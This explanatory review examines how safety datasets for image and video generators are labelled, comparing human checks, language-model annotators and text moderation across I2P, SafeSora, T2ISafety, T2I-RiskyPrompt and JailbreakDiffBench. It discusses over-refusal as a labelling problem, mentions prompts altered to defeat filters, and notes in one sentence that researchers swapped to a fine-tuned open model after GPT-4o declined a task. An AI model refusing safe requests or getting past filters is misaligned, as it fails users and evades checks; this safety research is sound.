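# Human Verification and Automated Labelling in Safety Datasets for Generative Models

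## What safety datasets are for and what their labels describe

A generative model produces text, pictures or video in response to a prompt, usually a sentence or paragraph that a user types. Some outputs are harmful, such as gore, sexual images of real people, or directions for a crime. A safety dataset is a collection of prompts with safety labels, and it often includes the outputs that models produced from those prompts. A safety label records a judgement of whether an item is harmful and, in most datasets, what kind of harm it involves. Researchers and companies use these datasets to measure how often a model produces harmful material and how reliably its filters catch it. Much of the work concerns text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney.

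Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) describe two uses for such datasets in *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*. Developers train filters or fine-tune the image model itself on the labelled items, and evaluators use similar datasets as benchmarks. An evaluator testing a model needs only prompts, because the model generates new outputs for someone to judge. Testing a filter requires both harmful and harmless labelled items, since a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts alone. Most image benchmarks release only risky prompts, as *InGuard* (2026) points out, so on their own they cannot be used to measure how often a filter blocks harmless requests. For that purpose, *OVERT* (2025) provides 4,600 harmless prompts that merely look risky, alongside 1,785 unsafe ones.

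### How a dataset comes together

Dataset builders usually start from a list of harms. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases its 6 categories and 14 subcategories on the usage policies of four image platforms and three large technology companies. *SAFESORA* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a dataset for text-to-video models, adapts film and media rating schemes into 12 categories.

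Dataset builders then collect prompts from users' public posts or older datasets, or have a language model write them. Zhang and colleagues gathered 12,251 prompts from a mix of sources. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite the prompts in a clearer and more uniform style, and dropped any that closely resembled another.

Safety datasets can be labelled in several ways. Automated text moderation software reads only the text and returns a harm score or a category. A model annotator is a general language or vision-language model instructed to label items in place of a person. In human verification, people check all or a sample of the labels or outputs. Zhang and colleagues combined the last two methods by having GPT-4o propose a category for each prompt and people check it.

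Some datasets stop there, while others also include generated outputs and judgments of them. Zhang and colleagues ran their prompts through two image models, and reviewers discarded the prompts whose pictures lacked the intended harm, a step called validity filtering. This left 6,432 prompts with 20,792 pictures. The reviewers also wrote risk reasons for these, which are notes on the visual element that makes a picture harmful.

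If someone labels a prompt before the model produces any output, the label can describe only the prompt's text or a guess at what the output will be.

### Wording, aim and output

A safety label can describe the prompt's wording, the user's aim, or the model's output. The label target is whichever of these the label describes. For many prompts, the choice of target makes no difference to the label, because a plainly violent request tends to have violent words, a violent purpose and a violent result. The choice does make a difference for the invented prompts below.

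| Prompt | Wording | User's aim | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weather map of a bomb cyclone over the Atlantic | Alarming to a keyword list | Harmless | Harmless |
| The field at Waterloo on the morning after the battle | Plain | Historical interest | Possibly full of corpses |
| A surgical wound on its fifth day, for a nursing textbook | Alarming | Medical teaching | Graphic, as the purpose requires |
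| A marble statue of a nude Venus in a museum | Alarming to a keyword list | Harmless | Nude, and harmful only under a strict rule |
| A cheerful birthday card for a former partner who has asked me to stop writing | Plain | Harassment | Harmless if seen alone |

Wording is the easiest thing to label, because a list of forbidden words is enough. Such a list would flag the cyclone but not the birthday card. Wording and aim also differ when a user supplies someone else's words, as when the recipient of a threatening letter asks for a translation. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) studies this situation.

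A user's intent is harder to label because nobody can determine it with certainty from the text. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) sort prompts to OpenAI's chat models into benign, malicious and dual-use. Dual-use prompts look legitimate but could lead to harm if answered in enough detail. The researchers assign these classes from the prompt alone. They concede that intent is fairly subjective and that their classifier leans towards caution, so some prompts it labels malicious are arguably dual-use. Intent still matters in the policy they describe. If a user says they intend to do harm, the model should decline to provide even general information that it could give to anyone else.

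Bavalatti and colleagues also define a harmful prompt by its aim. The prompt must be intended to generate images that could cause harm, and a human must be able to recognise it readily as such. Prompts that lead to harmful pictures without asking for them go into a separate "benign" class. The Waterloo prompt therefore counts as harmless whatever the picture shows. This definition is sensible for studying what people ask for, but it makes it harder to assess what a child will see on the screen.

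Labelling the output avoids guessing about the user, but it requires a rule about what counts as harm, and reasonable rules differ. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, remark that a professional artist and a four-year-old have different requirements, which is why the Venus is hard to label. A judge also can't always assess the output in isolation. Dai and colleagues asked annotators to label each video together with its prompt, because a video may seem harmless by itself but harmful given the request. BeaverTails, a dataset of chat exchanges that *Granite Guardian* (2024) uses for testing, likewise attaches its human labels to the prompt and response as a pair. The study of harmful text in harmless tasks, however, reports that fewer than 1% of answers were so ambiguous that even human annotators had to consult the context.

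The dataset of Dai and colleagues has labels for both prompts and prompt-video pairs. Of the prompts, 48.61% could induce a harmful video, but only 23.71% of the prompt-video pairs received any harm label. These percentages cannot be subtracted from each other because some prompts yielded more videos than others. Dai and colleagues suggest that one likely cause of the difference is that the video models of the time followed instructions poorly, so some of the harm in the text did not appear in the videos.

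### The distinction in symbols

Write *p* for the prompt. A label produced from the text is then a function of *p* alone, *t(p)*, with the value 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Harm in the output depends on more than that:

P(harmful output | *p*, *G*, *z*)

Here *G* is the model and *z* is the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices the model makes. A diffusion model, a common type of image model, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, so a different seed produces different starting noise and a different picture. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026) defines its detection task in almost these terms, as a function of prompt, model and seed that equals 1 when the picture contains unsafe content. If the prompt, model, seed and other settings are all fixed, the model returns the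 same picture each time, and any remaining uncertainty comes from the judge.

Users seldom choose a seed, so the useful quantity for a prompt is *h(p, G)*, the fraction of seeds that produce a harmful picture. If *h* is 0.4, four pictures in ten are harmful, so the label "harmful" is wrong for six of the ten and the label "harmless" is wrong for four. The error rate of *t(p)* on a prompt therefore cannot fall below the smaller of *h* and 1 − *h*, however good the software behind it is.

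Prompts that produce unsafe pictures only some of the time appear to be common. Liu and colleagues report results for ten seeds per prompt on I2P, the set of 4,703 real users' prompts that Schramowski and colleagues published. They found that 82.77% of the prompts gave at least one unsafe picture, but only 32.28% of all pictures were unsafe, so the prompts that gave any unsafe pictures did so about four times in ten on average. The 82.77% may be too high, because Liu and colleagues rely on a vision-language model to label the pictures, and small error rates add up over ten pictures. If its errors were independent, a model that wrongly flags 5% of harmless pictures would flag at least one picture for 40% of the prompts that gave only harmless ones.

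The choice of model can affect whether a prompt produces harmful images more than the choice of seed does. Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to eight image models and measured the risk ratio, the share of prompts for which at least one of two outputs was harmful. For explicit pornography, the ratio was 0.976 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.208 with PixArt. For bloody content, it was 0.676 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.912 with PixArt. No single set of text labels could match the outputs of both models. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the variation to more capable models following complicated requests more faithfully, and part to developers who address pornography first and neglect other harms.

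Training data is another cause, and an experiment by Schramowski and colleagues isolates its effect fairly well. They prompted Stable Diffusion with the name of a country followed by "body" and generated 100 pictures for each of 50 countries. An automatic detector found nudity in about 35% of the pictures on average, and in over 75% of those for Japan. The researchers attribute the difference to the web pictures that accompany such words in the model's training data. Someone labelling these prompts from the text alone would have no reason to treat one country differently from another.

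Even two modes of one product can produce policy-violating images at different rates. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports results for prompts that the company wrote to provoke violations. In the standard mode, 22.0% of the generated images violated policy. In the "thinking" mode, which reasons before generating an image, the rate on the same prompts was 6.7%, because OpenAI had trained that mode to turn such requests into safe images.

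A text label can still be correct about the text it describes. A service that screens requests before generating images can judge only the text, and it may want to refuse some requests regardless of the image they would produce.

### Refusal as a third outcome

Chat models sample their words partly at random, so their answers to the same prompt vary, as generated pictures do. Yuan and colleagues therefore generated four answers to each test prompt and graded each one separately. A chat model can also decline to answer, which a label for harm in the output does not record.

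*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the question of how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a running program, to show why labelling only harm in the response is not enough. A correct answer and a refusal to assist with violence are both harmless, so they get the same label, even though the refusal fails to answer a safe question. *WildGuard* therefore labels harm in the prompt, harm in the response, and refusal separately.

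Whether a refusal is appropriate depends on the user's intent, so an evaluator needs a label for intent as well as outcome. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) uses matched prompts that keep the task fixed and vary the intent. Models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across versions of the same task. Refusal is also less binary than it used to be. The models that Yuan and colleagues describe can answer fully, decline and suggest an alternative, or answer in general terms without operational detail. For instance, they may answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods.

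Image services now report something similar. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models it covers, 77.0% of provocative test prompts produced safe pictures, 21.9% were blocked, and 1.09% produced unsafe pictures that would have reached the user. The service blocks some requests before it draws anything, so nobody can say whether those pictures would have been harmful. The blocked share also varies with the type of harm. The system blocked 89.1% of the prompts for sexual content and 9.2% of those for political content, while the share of unsafe pictures shown was around half a per cent or less in both cases.

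### Counting a labeller's errors

In a hypothetical example, a moderation program reads 1,000 prompts, and a model then generates one picture from each. A person looks at the pictures and decides which are harmful.

| | Picture harmful | Picture harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the prompt | 140 | 80 | 220 |
| Program passes the prompt | 60 | 720 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

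Recall is the share of harmful items that a labeller flags, here 140 of 200, or 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the labeller flags, here 80 of 800, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 140 of 220, or about 64%.

Precision depends heavily on how common harm is. If the same program, with the same recall and false-positive rate, receives 10,000 prompts of which 200 lead to harmful pictures, it flags 140 harmful items and 980 harmless ones. Its precision drops to 12.5%. Precision measured on a dataset full of harmful prompts is therefore a poor guide to precision on ordinary traffic.

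Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. In the table the program and the person agree on 860 items, or 0.86. Some of that is luck. The program flags 22% of items and the person 20%, so if each had flagged at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.22 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.80 = 0.668 of them. Kappa is the agreement above that level, divided by the most there could have been:

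κ = (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because harm is often rare. A program that flagged nothing would agree with this person on 80% of the items but have a kappa of 0. For three or more annotators per item, researchers often use a related measure, Fleiss' kappa.

All these figures compare a labeller with a reference, which has its own label target. Rao and colleagues give an example using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Llama-Guard2, an open moderation model, scored 90.8 out of 100 at finding harmful responses in one test set. When they used its verdicts to detect refusals in the same set, counting every harmless response as a refusal, it scored 64.1. A labeller's score can also fall when the image model changes. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, the filter that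 reads prompts caught 77.2% of the harmful pictures from the standard mode and 47.8% of those from the thinking mode.

### The charge against text-only labels

Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier datasets of prompts for image models for relying on automated text moderation without human verification. They write that, as a result, the labels are coarse and the prompts seldom produce the intended harm.

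Both parts of the complaint, coarseness and weakness, are plausible because a text label is assigned without looking at the picture. Labels are coarse when they don't finely distinguish harms by category, severity, or the element that makes an item harmful. Software that processes only text can name a category, but it can't identify what in the picture makes it harmful. To understand the weakness, suppose a builder keeps only the 220 flagged prompts in the table above. The dataset's prompt effectiveness, the share of generated outputs that are harmful, then equals the program's precision, which is 64% with that model and may be quite different with another. The builder also loses the 60 innocent-sounding prompts that led to harmful pictures, and for some purposes those are the most interesting prompts in the collection.

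The complaint is weaker as a description of what earlier builders did and what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues list the video dataset of Dai and colleagues among those without human verification, but people labelled all 57,333 of its prompt-video pairs. Dai and colleagues used GPT-4 for the first sorting of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues also blame weak prompts on unclear writing, which is a separate problem from missing verification and needs a different remedy. They rewrote their own prompts, had people check the categories and filtered the prompts for validity, so any of these steps could explain a better result for the finished dataset.

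## How six prompt datasets were collected and labelled

The complaint about missing human verification is aimed at specific datasets, so readers can check it against the reported methods for each. I2P, Unsafe Diffusion, T2VSafetyBench, SafeSora and T2ISafety are the five older datasets discussed here. Zhang and colleagues built the sixth, T2I-RiskyPrompt, as an improvement on them. The relevant facts about each dataset are where its prompts came from, who or what assigned the labels, and whether a person looked at the prompt, the output or neither.

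### Prompts found through their pictures

I2P and Unsafe Diffusion both draw on Lexica, a search site that stores user-made Stable Diffusion images with their prompts.

Schramowski and colleagues, who built I2P, first tried to reuse toxic prompts designed for testing language models. Those prompts don't describe anything visible, and Stable Diffusion mostly turned them into pictures of jumbled letters. The researchers then chose seven kinds of inappropriate content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They described these with 26 keywords and phrases, such as "bullying", "eating disorder" and "vandalism", searched Lexica for each one, and took the prompts behind the top 250 pictures from each search. This could have given at most 6,500 prompts, and 4,703 remained after they merged duplicates.

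The search method determines what an I2P category means. Lexica uses CLIP, a model that represents texts and pictures as points in one space and places a picture close to words that fit it. The site returns the pictures nearest to the search phrase. A prompt is therefore in I2P's "harassment" category because a picture that a user once made with it lay near a word like "bullying". The search did not use the prompt's own wording. No one set a minimum closeness, so a search for 250 pictures returns 250 even if fewer show what the phrase describes. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts are not guaranteed to produce inappropriate pictures.

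The researchers generated ten pictures for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran two image classifiers on them. The first, Q16, was trained on photographs that people in the United States had scored from 1 for immoral to 5 for praiseworthy, with an average below 2.5 treated as inappropriate. Those photographs included little nudity, so the researchers added NudeNet, a nudity detector, and counted only exposed genitalia. They counted a picture as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. On average, the classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures, with category averages from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

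Each I2P prompt thus comes with a rough estimate of *h(p, G)*, the fraction of seeds for which one particular model gives a harmful picture. The researchers mark a prompt as "hard" if at least half of its ten pictures are inappropriate, but a prompt with a true fraction of 0.4 would meet that threshold about 37% of the time by chance. The classifiers also make mistakes. Schramowski and colleagues note that Q16 flags some unobjectionable pictures, and their results imply a false-positive rate of roughly 9%.

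The I2P researchers scored every prompt with the Perspective API, a text moderation service that rates toxicity. They published the scores as extra information but did not use them to select or categorise prompts. Only 1.5% of the prompts counted as toxic, so selecting prompts by these scores would have excluded nearly all of I2P.

Schramowski and colleagues wrote the collection scripts and validated the results by "manual inspection", without using crowdworkers. They don't say how many prompts they inspected or give a rule for rejecting one.

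Unsafe Diffusion, which Qu and colleagues published in 2023, is much smaller. Zhang and colleagues describe it as 434 real users' prompts from Lexica associated with pornography, violence, disturbing content and hate speech. The dataset also includes pictures from four image models, which Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) used to test image classifiers in *T2ISafety*. Such a test requires a label for each picture, but neither Zhang's group nor Li and Shi's explains who assigned the labels.

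### Labels from language models

Li and colleagues instead started from the text. They pooled prompts from large public collections such as DiffusionDB and JourneyDB, which hold requests to image generators, and VidProM, which holds requests to video generators. They removed near-duplicates and stripped out web addresses and strings of random symbols. About 70,000 prompts remained.

The pooled prompts had no harm categories, so the researchers used language models to assign them. They compared several models on a small set of prompts that people had labelled, and chose Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, Qwen1.5-72B and a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2. Each model received the list of categories and a few worked examples, and had to give a brief reason before naming a category. The researchers accepted a category only when all three models agreed on it.

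Three people then independently labelled a random sample of the prompts and cross-checked one another's work. Their labels matched the automatic ones about 94% of the time. An audit sample like this gives an estimate of how many labels in the whole collection are wrong, but it doesn't identify the wrong ones outside the sample.

The unanimity rule probably also affected which prompts ended up in the dataset. Li and colleagues don't say what they did with prompts on which the three models disagreed. If they dropped them, the dataset lost many of its ambiguous requests, and its labels would look more reliable than the same models' labels would be on everything users type.

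The pictures took much more human work. Ten annotators labelled about 68,000 of them, some generated from part of the prompt collection and others taken from the web or existing photograph datasets. Two annotators independently judged whether each picture was safe and, if not, which category it belonged to. If they disagreed on either point, a third annotator labelled it and the majority decided. If a picture showed several kinds of harm, annotators recorded only the main one.

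Li and colleagues wanted these labels mainly to train ImageGuard, a model that judges pictures, which they then used to test image generators. They ran the tests with a separate set of 2,669 prompts. Of these, 1,787 concern toxic content, 646 concern privacy, and 236 are neutral descriptions of people that they designed by hand to measure fairness. The annotators therefore looked mostly at pictures made from other prompts. Li and colleagues don't describe using a picture's label to correct the label of its prompt.

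*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for video models that covers 12 aspects of safety. It combines real-world prompts, prompts written by language models, and prompts designed to get past safety measures. Zhang and colleagues put the total at 4,400. When Miao and colleagues evaluated video models, they compared GPT-4's assessments with manual reviews and found that the two generally correlated well. This is evidence of how well GPT-4 judges the models' behaviour, but it doesn't show whether anyone checked the categories of the prompts.

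### Labels on the finished video

People did more of the work on SafeSora than on any of the other five datasets. Dai and colleagues assembled 14,711 prompts for video models. Users had written 6,552 of these, of which 5,203 came from four Discord channels for video generation and 1,349, all harmful, came from VidProM. To balance the categories, the research team produced the other 8,159 by rewriting prompts for image models or composing new ones on chosen themes. GPT-4 did an initial sort of the prompts to identify those that might lead to harmful videos and exclude meaningless ones.

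Many of the users' prompts lacked enough detail for a video model to work with. Dai and colleagues give the example of a request for a war video that specifies no scene or characters. They used language models to expand some of the prompts, and 42.30% of the videos came from expanded versions. The annotators' label, however, applies to the user's original prompt and the finished video. A video may therefore be harmless because of the expansion rather than the video model, and in at least one published example the expanded text is noticeably milder than the request. The dataset includes the text each model received, so later researchers can separate these cases.

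Crowdworkers compared two videos made for the same prompt. They ticked any of 12 harm categories that applied to each video, then chose the safer of the two. Dai and colleagues say that the harm labels served primarily to guide this choice and are to some degree subjective. They also suspect that some crowdworkers stopped ticking once they had found the most suitable category. A video with one label may therefore belong in several categories, but it would count as harmful either way.

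A professional quality control department reviewed the annotations, and the researchers spot-checked 20% of them. The researchers also checked for contradictions, marking a comparison as invalid if a crowdworker gave only one of the two videos a harm label but then chose that video as the safer one.

Of the 57,333 labelled pairs, 76.29% were safe. Dai and colleagues kept the safe pairs, including those whose prompts look dangerous. For instance, a prompt asking for dead astronauts floating in space is labelled "safety critical", but crowdworkers marked both of its videos as safe. Researchers need such examples to study how harm in a request carries over into a video, but not if they only want prompts that reliably produce harm.

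### The six steps of T2I-RiskyPrompt

Zhang and colleagues wanted prompts of that reliable kind, and they give a step-by-step account of how they obtained them.

1. They collected 12,251 prompts. Those on pornography, violence and disturbing content came from I2P, T2VSafetyBench and SafeSora. For copyright, they showed GPT-4 pictures of 143 Disney characters and 60 Pokémon and obtained five prompts for each, which made 1,015, and they derived another 1,000 prompts from the logos of 200 companies. For illegal activities, they had GPT-4o name visual elements associated with each activity and made prompts from random combinations of these.

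2. GPT-4o polished the prompts, adding specific scenes and details within a limit of 70 tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes. GPT-4o declined to polish the sexual prompts, and the researchers used a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, for those.

3. They measured how similar each prompt was to all the others, using CLIP, and discarded a prompt if its highest similarity exceeded 0.8.

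4. GPT-4o assigned each prompt to one or more of the 14 subcategories, and people checked the assignments. About one prompt in six ended up with two or more labels.

5. For the validity filtering, they used Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX with two fixed seeds each, which gave four pictures per prompt. Reviewers cross-checked their judgements of the pictures before removing a prompt.

6. Reviewers went through the harmful pictures and wrote the risk reasons.

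Much of the material came from the datasets that Zhang and colleagues criticize, but the prompts were polished, so few can still read as their users wrote them. None of the three collection routes accounts for the prompts on political figures and political metaphors, two of the 14 subcategories.

The order of the steps affects how much the human check in step 4 can establish. The polishing instruction in step 2 told GPT-4o to emphasize a named category, so each prompt must already have had a provisional category from its source. GPT-4o then labelled texts that it had just rewritten to make their category obvious. GPT-4o and the human checkers should agree easily on such texts, so their agreement would be weak evidence of how well the procedure works on the vaguer, messier prompts that people type. In describing the human check, Zhang and colleagues give neither the number of checkers nor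 the share of labels they changed.

Some of the final categories reflect the pictures as well as the text. Zhang and colleagues divide pornography into explicit and borderline subcategories. They observed that Stable Diffusion 3, whose safety training suppresses explicit content, often produced borderline pictures from explicit prompts. When a prompt's pictures contained both kinds of content, they gave the prompt both labels. The model's safety training therefore affected the prompt labels, and a builder who used different models might have labelled some prompts differently.

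It isn't clear how many of a prompt's four pictures had to be harmful for the prompt to pass step 5. The reviewers evidently didn't require all four, because the 6,432 prompts that passed would have produced 25,728 pictures, and the dataset has 20,792 harmful ones, or about 3.2 per prompt. If one was enough, the filter was fairly lenient towards weak prompts, because a prompt that produces a harmful picture one time in five has a 59% chance of producing at least one in four attempts (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59).

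The similarity filter, category check and validity filter together removed 5,819 prompts, but in describing these steps, Zhang and colleagues don't report how many each one removed. The number of prompts that passed the category check and then failed because of their pictures would have been direct evidence for their argument, since it would have shown how often a text label fails to predict the output even after a person has approved it.

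### The six datasets compared

The table gives the total number of prompts in each dataset. For Unsafe Diffusion and T2VSafetyBench, it uses the prompt counts and label sources reported by Zhang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Prompts | Where the prompts came from | What assigned the labels | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 | Lexica search results for 26 keywords | Picture search for the category; image classifiers for the share of harmful pictures | Search results, to an unstated extent |
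| Unsafe Diffusion | 434 | Users' prompts on Lexica | Text moderation, according to Zhang and colleagues | Nothing, according to Zhang and colleagues |
| T2VSafetyBench | 4,400 | Real-world prompts, language models and attack methods | Text moderation, according to Zhang and colleagues | Evaluation results, for comparison with GPT-4 |
| SafeSora | 14,711 | Discord users, VidProM and the research team | GPT-4 for prompts; crowdworkers for prompt-video pairs | All 57,333 pairs, with a second review |
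| T2ISafety | About 70,000 | Public collections of prompts | Three language models in agreement; annotators for pictures | A random sample of prompt labels; about 68,000 pictures |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt | 6,432 | Older datasets and prompts from GPT-4 and GPT-4o | GPT-4o for categories; reviewers for risk reasons | Prompt categories, and four pictures per prompt |

### Did the older datasets rely on text moderation alone?

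Zhang and colleagues say twice that dataset builders labelled prompts without human verification. In their introduction, they say this of a group that includes Unsafe Diffusion, I2P and SafeSora. In their review of recent work, they say it of T2VSafetyBench, SafeSora, T2ISafety and SafeWatch, a system for screening videos, and write that the builders relied "solely on automated text moderation" to label prompts.

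The description of the software doesn't fit I2P, whose categories came from a search over pictures and whose harm percentages came from image classifiers. It fits SafeSora and T2ISafety somewhat better, because language models labelled the prompts in both from the text alone. But language models can take account of context that a keyword list or a toxicity score misses. If "text moderation" is broad enough to cover GPT-4 sorting prompts for SafeSora, it also covers GPT-4o assigning categories in T2I-RiskyPrompt. The difference would then be that a human check followed the labelling in T2I-RiskyPrompt.

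The claim that nobody verified anything is harder to defend. It is wrong for T2ISafety, because three people checked a random sample of the prompt labels, and Li and colleagues report the result. This was much less than a full check, but it was human verification. SafeSora's human labels on prompt-video pairs also count against the claim. Zhang and colleagues could reply that they were writing about labels on prompts, and that Dai and colleagues mention only GPT-4 when they explain how they sorted the prompts. That is a fair reading of Dai and colleagues' sentence, and it would make the claim roughly true of SafeSora's prompt labels, but it leaves out the human labels that are the main reason for using the dataset.

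Zhang and colleagues say that SafeSora lacks human annotation, but they may have used a figure from its human labels. In their comparison of datasets, they list SafeSora as having 3,488 prompts, whereas Dai and colleagues report 14,711. Crowdworkers gave a harm label to 23.71% of SafeSora's prompt-video pairs, and 23.71% of 14,711 rounds to 3,488. This may be a coincidence, or Zhang and colleagues may have applied the percentage of pairs to the number of prompts.

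The evidence on the other datasets is less decisive. The claim that I2P lacks human validation is close to true in practice, because the extent of its inspection is unstated and users can't be sure that any particular prompt was checked. The manual reviews that Miao and colleagues report for T2VSafetyBench show that people took part in the evaluation, but not that anyone checked the prompt labels.

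Zhang and colleagues' criticism is better supported when it concerns prompts that fail to produce the intended harm than when it concerns the accuracy of the categories, which several earlier teams had checked in some way. The descriptions of I2P and of the T2ISafety test prompts mention no stage at which a person compared each prompt with its output and then corrected or removed mismatched prompts. In SafeSora, people did see each prompt with its videos, almost four per prompt on average, but Dai and colleagues were studying human preferences and had no reason to discard a prompt because its videos were safe. Zhang and colleagues had reviewers compare prompts with their outputs and removed prompts based on the results.

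## What keyword lists and text moderation get wrong

Zhang and colleagues object to safety labels that nobody checked. How serious this problem is depends on how often such labels are wrong, and Jin, Weng and colleagues provide detailed evidence for image prompts in *JailbreakDiffBench*. They had people relabel prompts from several older collections, including all of I2P, and then ran ten text-reading tools on prompts with human labels.

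### What annotators found in I2P

Five annotators sorted I2P's 4,703 prompts into nine kinds of harm, plus an "others" class for prompts that are safe or unrelated to image generation. The table compares their labels with I2P's original ones.

| Class | Prompts after relabelling | Share | Share under I2P's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others (safe or irrelevant) | 1,708 | 36.3% | 0% |
| Copyright | 1,651 | 35.1% | 0% |
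| Political content or disinformation | 482 | 10.2% | 0% |
| Shocking content | 372 | 7.9% | 14.8% |
| Illegal activities | 208 | 4.4% | 13.4% |
| Sexual content | 122 | 2.6% | 17.7% |
| Physical harm or violence | 114 | 2.4% | 14.1% |
| Hate | 37 | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Harassment | 6 | 0.1% | 13.3% |
| Abuse | 3 | 0.1% | 0% |

The original shares add up to about 77%. The rest are probably prompts from I2P's self-harm category, which the new list includes under physical harm.

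The clearest disagreement is over the 1,708 prompts in the first row, in which the annotators found none of the nine harms. I2P had no copyright or political category, so the 2,133 prompts in those classes could not have received the labels that Jin and colleagues now consider correct, and they go too far in calling the copyright prompts misclassified. Their definitions are also broad. According to the supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench*, a prompt belongs in the political class if it refers to a famous person, and in the copyright class if it includes a famous character, a brand logo or copyrighted artwork. A prompt for a flattering portrait of a film star would therefore count as harmful under these definitions but not under I2P's.

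The new labels don't show how many of those 2,133 prompts also contain a harm from I2P's list. The annotators put each prompt in a single class, so they had to choose one when, for example, a prompt put a well-known cartoon character in a violent scene. The share of I2P prompts whose text contains a harm of the kind I2P set out to cover could therefore be anywhere from 18.3% to 63.7%. The lower figure is the share of prompts in the remaining harm categories, which have 862 prompts. The share would reach the higher figure if every copyright and political prompt also contained one of the older harms.

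Schramowski and colleagues could reply that their claim was about pictures. Image classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures, and annotators who read only the prompts can't refute that. A prompt that reads as safe but produces a harmful picture meets I2P's standard but not the annotators'. Comparing pictures from the 1,708 "others" with those from the remaining prompts would help settle the disagreement, but Jin and colleagues report no such comparison.

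This reply works less well for the category names. More than one in eight I2P prompts is labelled harassment, but the annotators found six cases of harassment in the whole collection. The image classifiers can't confirm the category either, because they detect only whether a picture is inappropriate or shows nudity. A researcher who needs prompts about harassment shouldn't rely on I2P's label to find them.

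### Prompts chosen by an automatic score

I2P's categories came from a picture search, so errors in them are weak evidence about text moderation. The relabelling of DiffusionDB prompts is closer to a direct test. Jin and colleagues took the 2,020 prompts that an automatic score had ranked as the most harmful. Annotators judged 1,101 of them (54.5%) to be safe or irrelevant and placed another 420 in the copyright and political classes. The remaining 499, about one in four, contained hate, violence, sexual content or another conventional harm. DiffusionDB covers 14 million pictures, and a score should be most reliable at the very top of such a ranking.

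A prompt's origin was an even worse guide. The annotators labelled 371 of 500 texts from 4chan, a message board notorious for toxic posts, as "others", although some of these may be offensive without describing a picture.

### Ten tools against human labels

To test text tools, Jin and colleagues assembled 10,000 harmless prompts from DiffusionDB and 5,750 harmful ones, including 2,000 that other researchers had altered to defeat filters. The altered prompts matter less to someone labelling ordinary prompts, so the table also gives recall on the other 3,750, calculated from the results for each category.

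| Tool | Recall, all harmful prompts | Recall without altered prompts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.156 | 0.17 | 0.0155 |
| Azure text moderation | 0.324 | 0.17 | 0.0024 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.438 | 0.30 | 0.0014 |
| Google text moderation | 0.759 | 0.74 | 0.0963 |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 0.835 | 0.77 | 0.1462 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.840 | 0.79 | 0.1376 |
| GPT-4o | 0.908 | 0.90 | 0.5481 |
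| GPT-4o with worked examples | 0.867 | 0.84 | 0.2869 |

The keyword list missed five out of six harmful prompts. It flagged only 1.6% of the harmless prompts, fewer than most of the other tools did, although Jin and colleagues write that it produces many false positives. Among the commercial services, Azure's and OpenAI's missed most of the harmful prompts but almost never flagged a harmless one, while Google's caught about three quarters of the harmful prompts and flagged nearly one in ten of the harmless ones. GPT-4o, a general model used here as a model annotator, missed the fewest harmful prompts but flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

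Jin and colleagues report that Llama-Guard-3, an open moderation model from Meta, flagged no prompts, harmful or harmless, which looks like a fault in the set-up. They give its accuracy as 68.1%, but a tool that flagged nothing would be right on 63.5% of this test set.

The false-positive rates may be lower than they would be on ordinary traffic. The supplement describes using the same kind of score to select DiffusionDB's most benign prompts and its most harmful ones. If the 10,000 harmless prompts came from the most benign end of the ranking, few of them would contain the alarming words that lead a tool to flag an innocent request.

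Recall also varies by category. OpenAI's service caught 69.7% of the sexual prompts and about half of those involving hate or physical harm. It caught 15.6% of the shocking and political prompts, 11.6% of those on illegal activities, 5.1% on copyright and 3.5% on harassment. GPT-4o's lowest figure was 74.2%, for shocking content. A tool that flagged 55% of all prompts at random would catch about 55% of each category, so GPT-4o's figure is less impressive than it appears.

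### The same error rates on 10,000 prompts

Suppose a builder has 10,000 prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, and labels them with one of two tools from this test. Assume the tool has the same overall recall and false-positive rate as it did in the test.

| | OpenAI moderation service | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 438 | 908 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 562 | 92 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 13 | 4,933 |
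| Total flagged | 451 | 5,841 |
| Precision | 97% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 50% |

With OpenAI's service, the builder gets a small set of prompts, nearly all of them harmful. People who check the flagged prompts will remove the 13 mistakes, but they will never see the 562 harmful prompts that the service missed. With GPT-4o, the builder loses few harmful prompts, but people have to read 5,841 prompts to find 908 harmful ones. Accuracy is a poor guide to either problem, since a tool that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate on this data.

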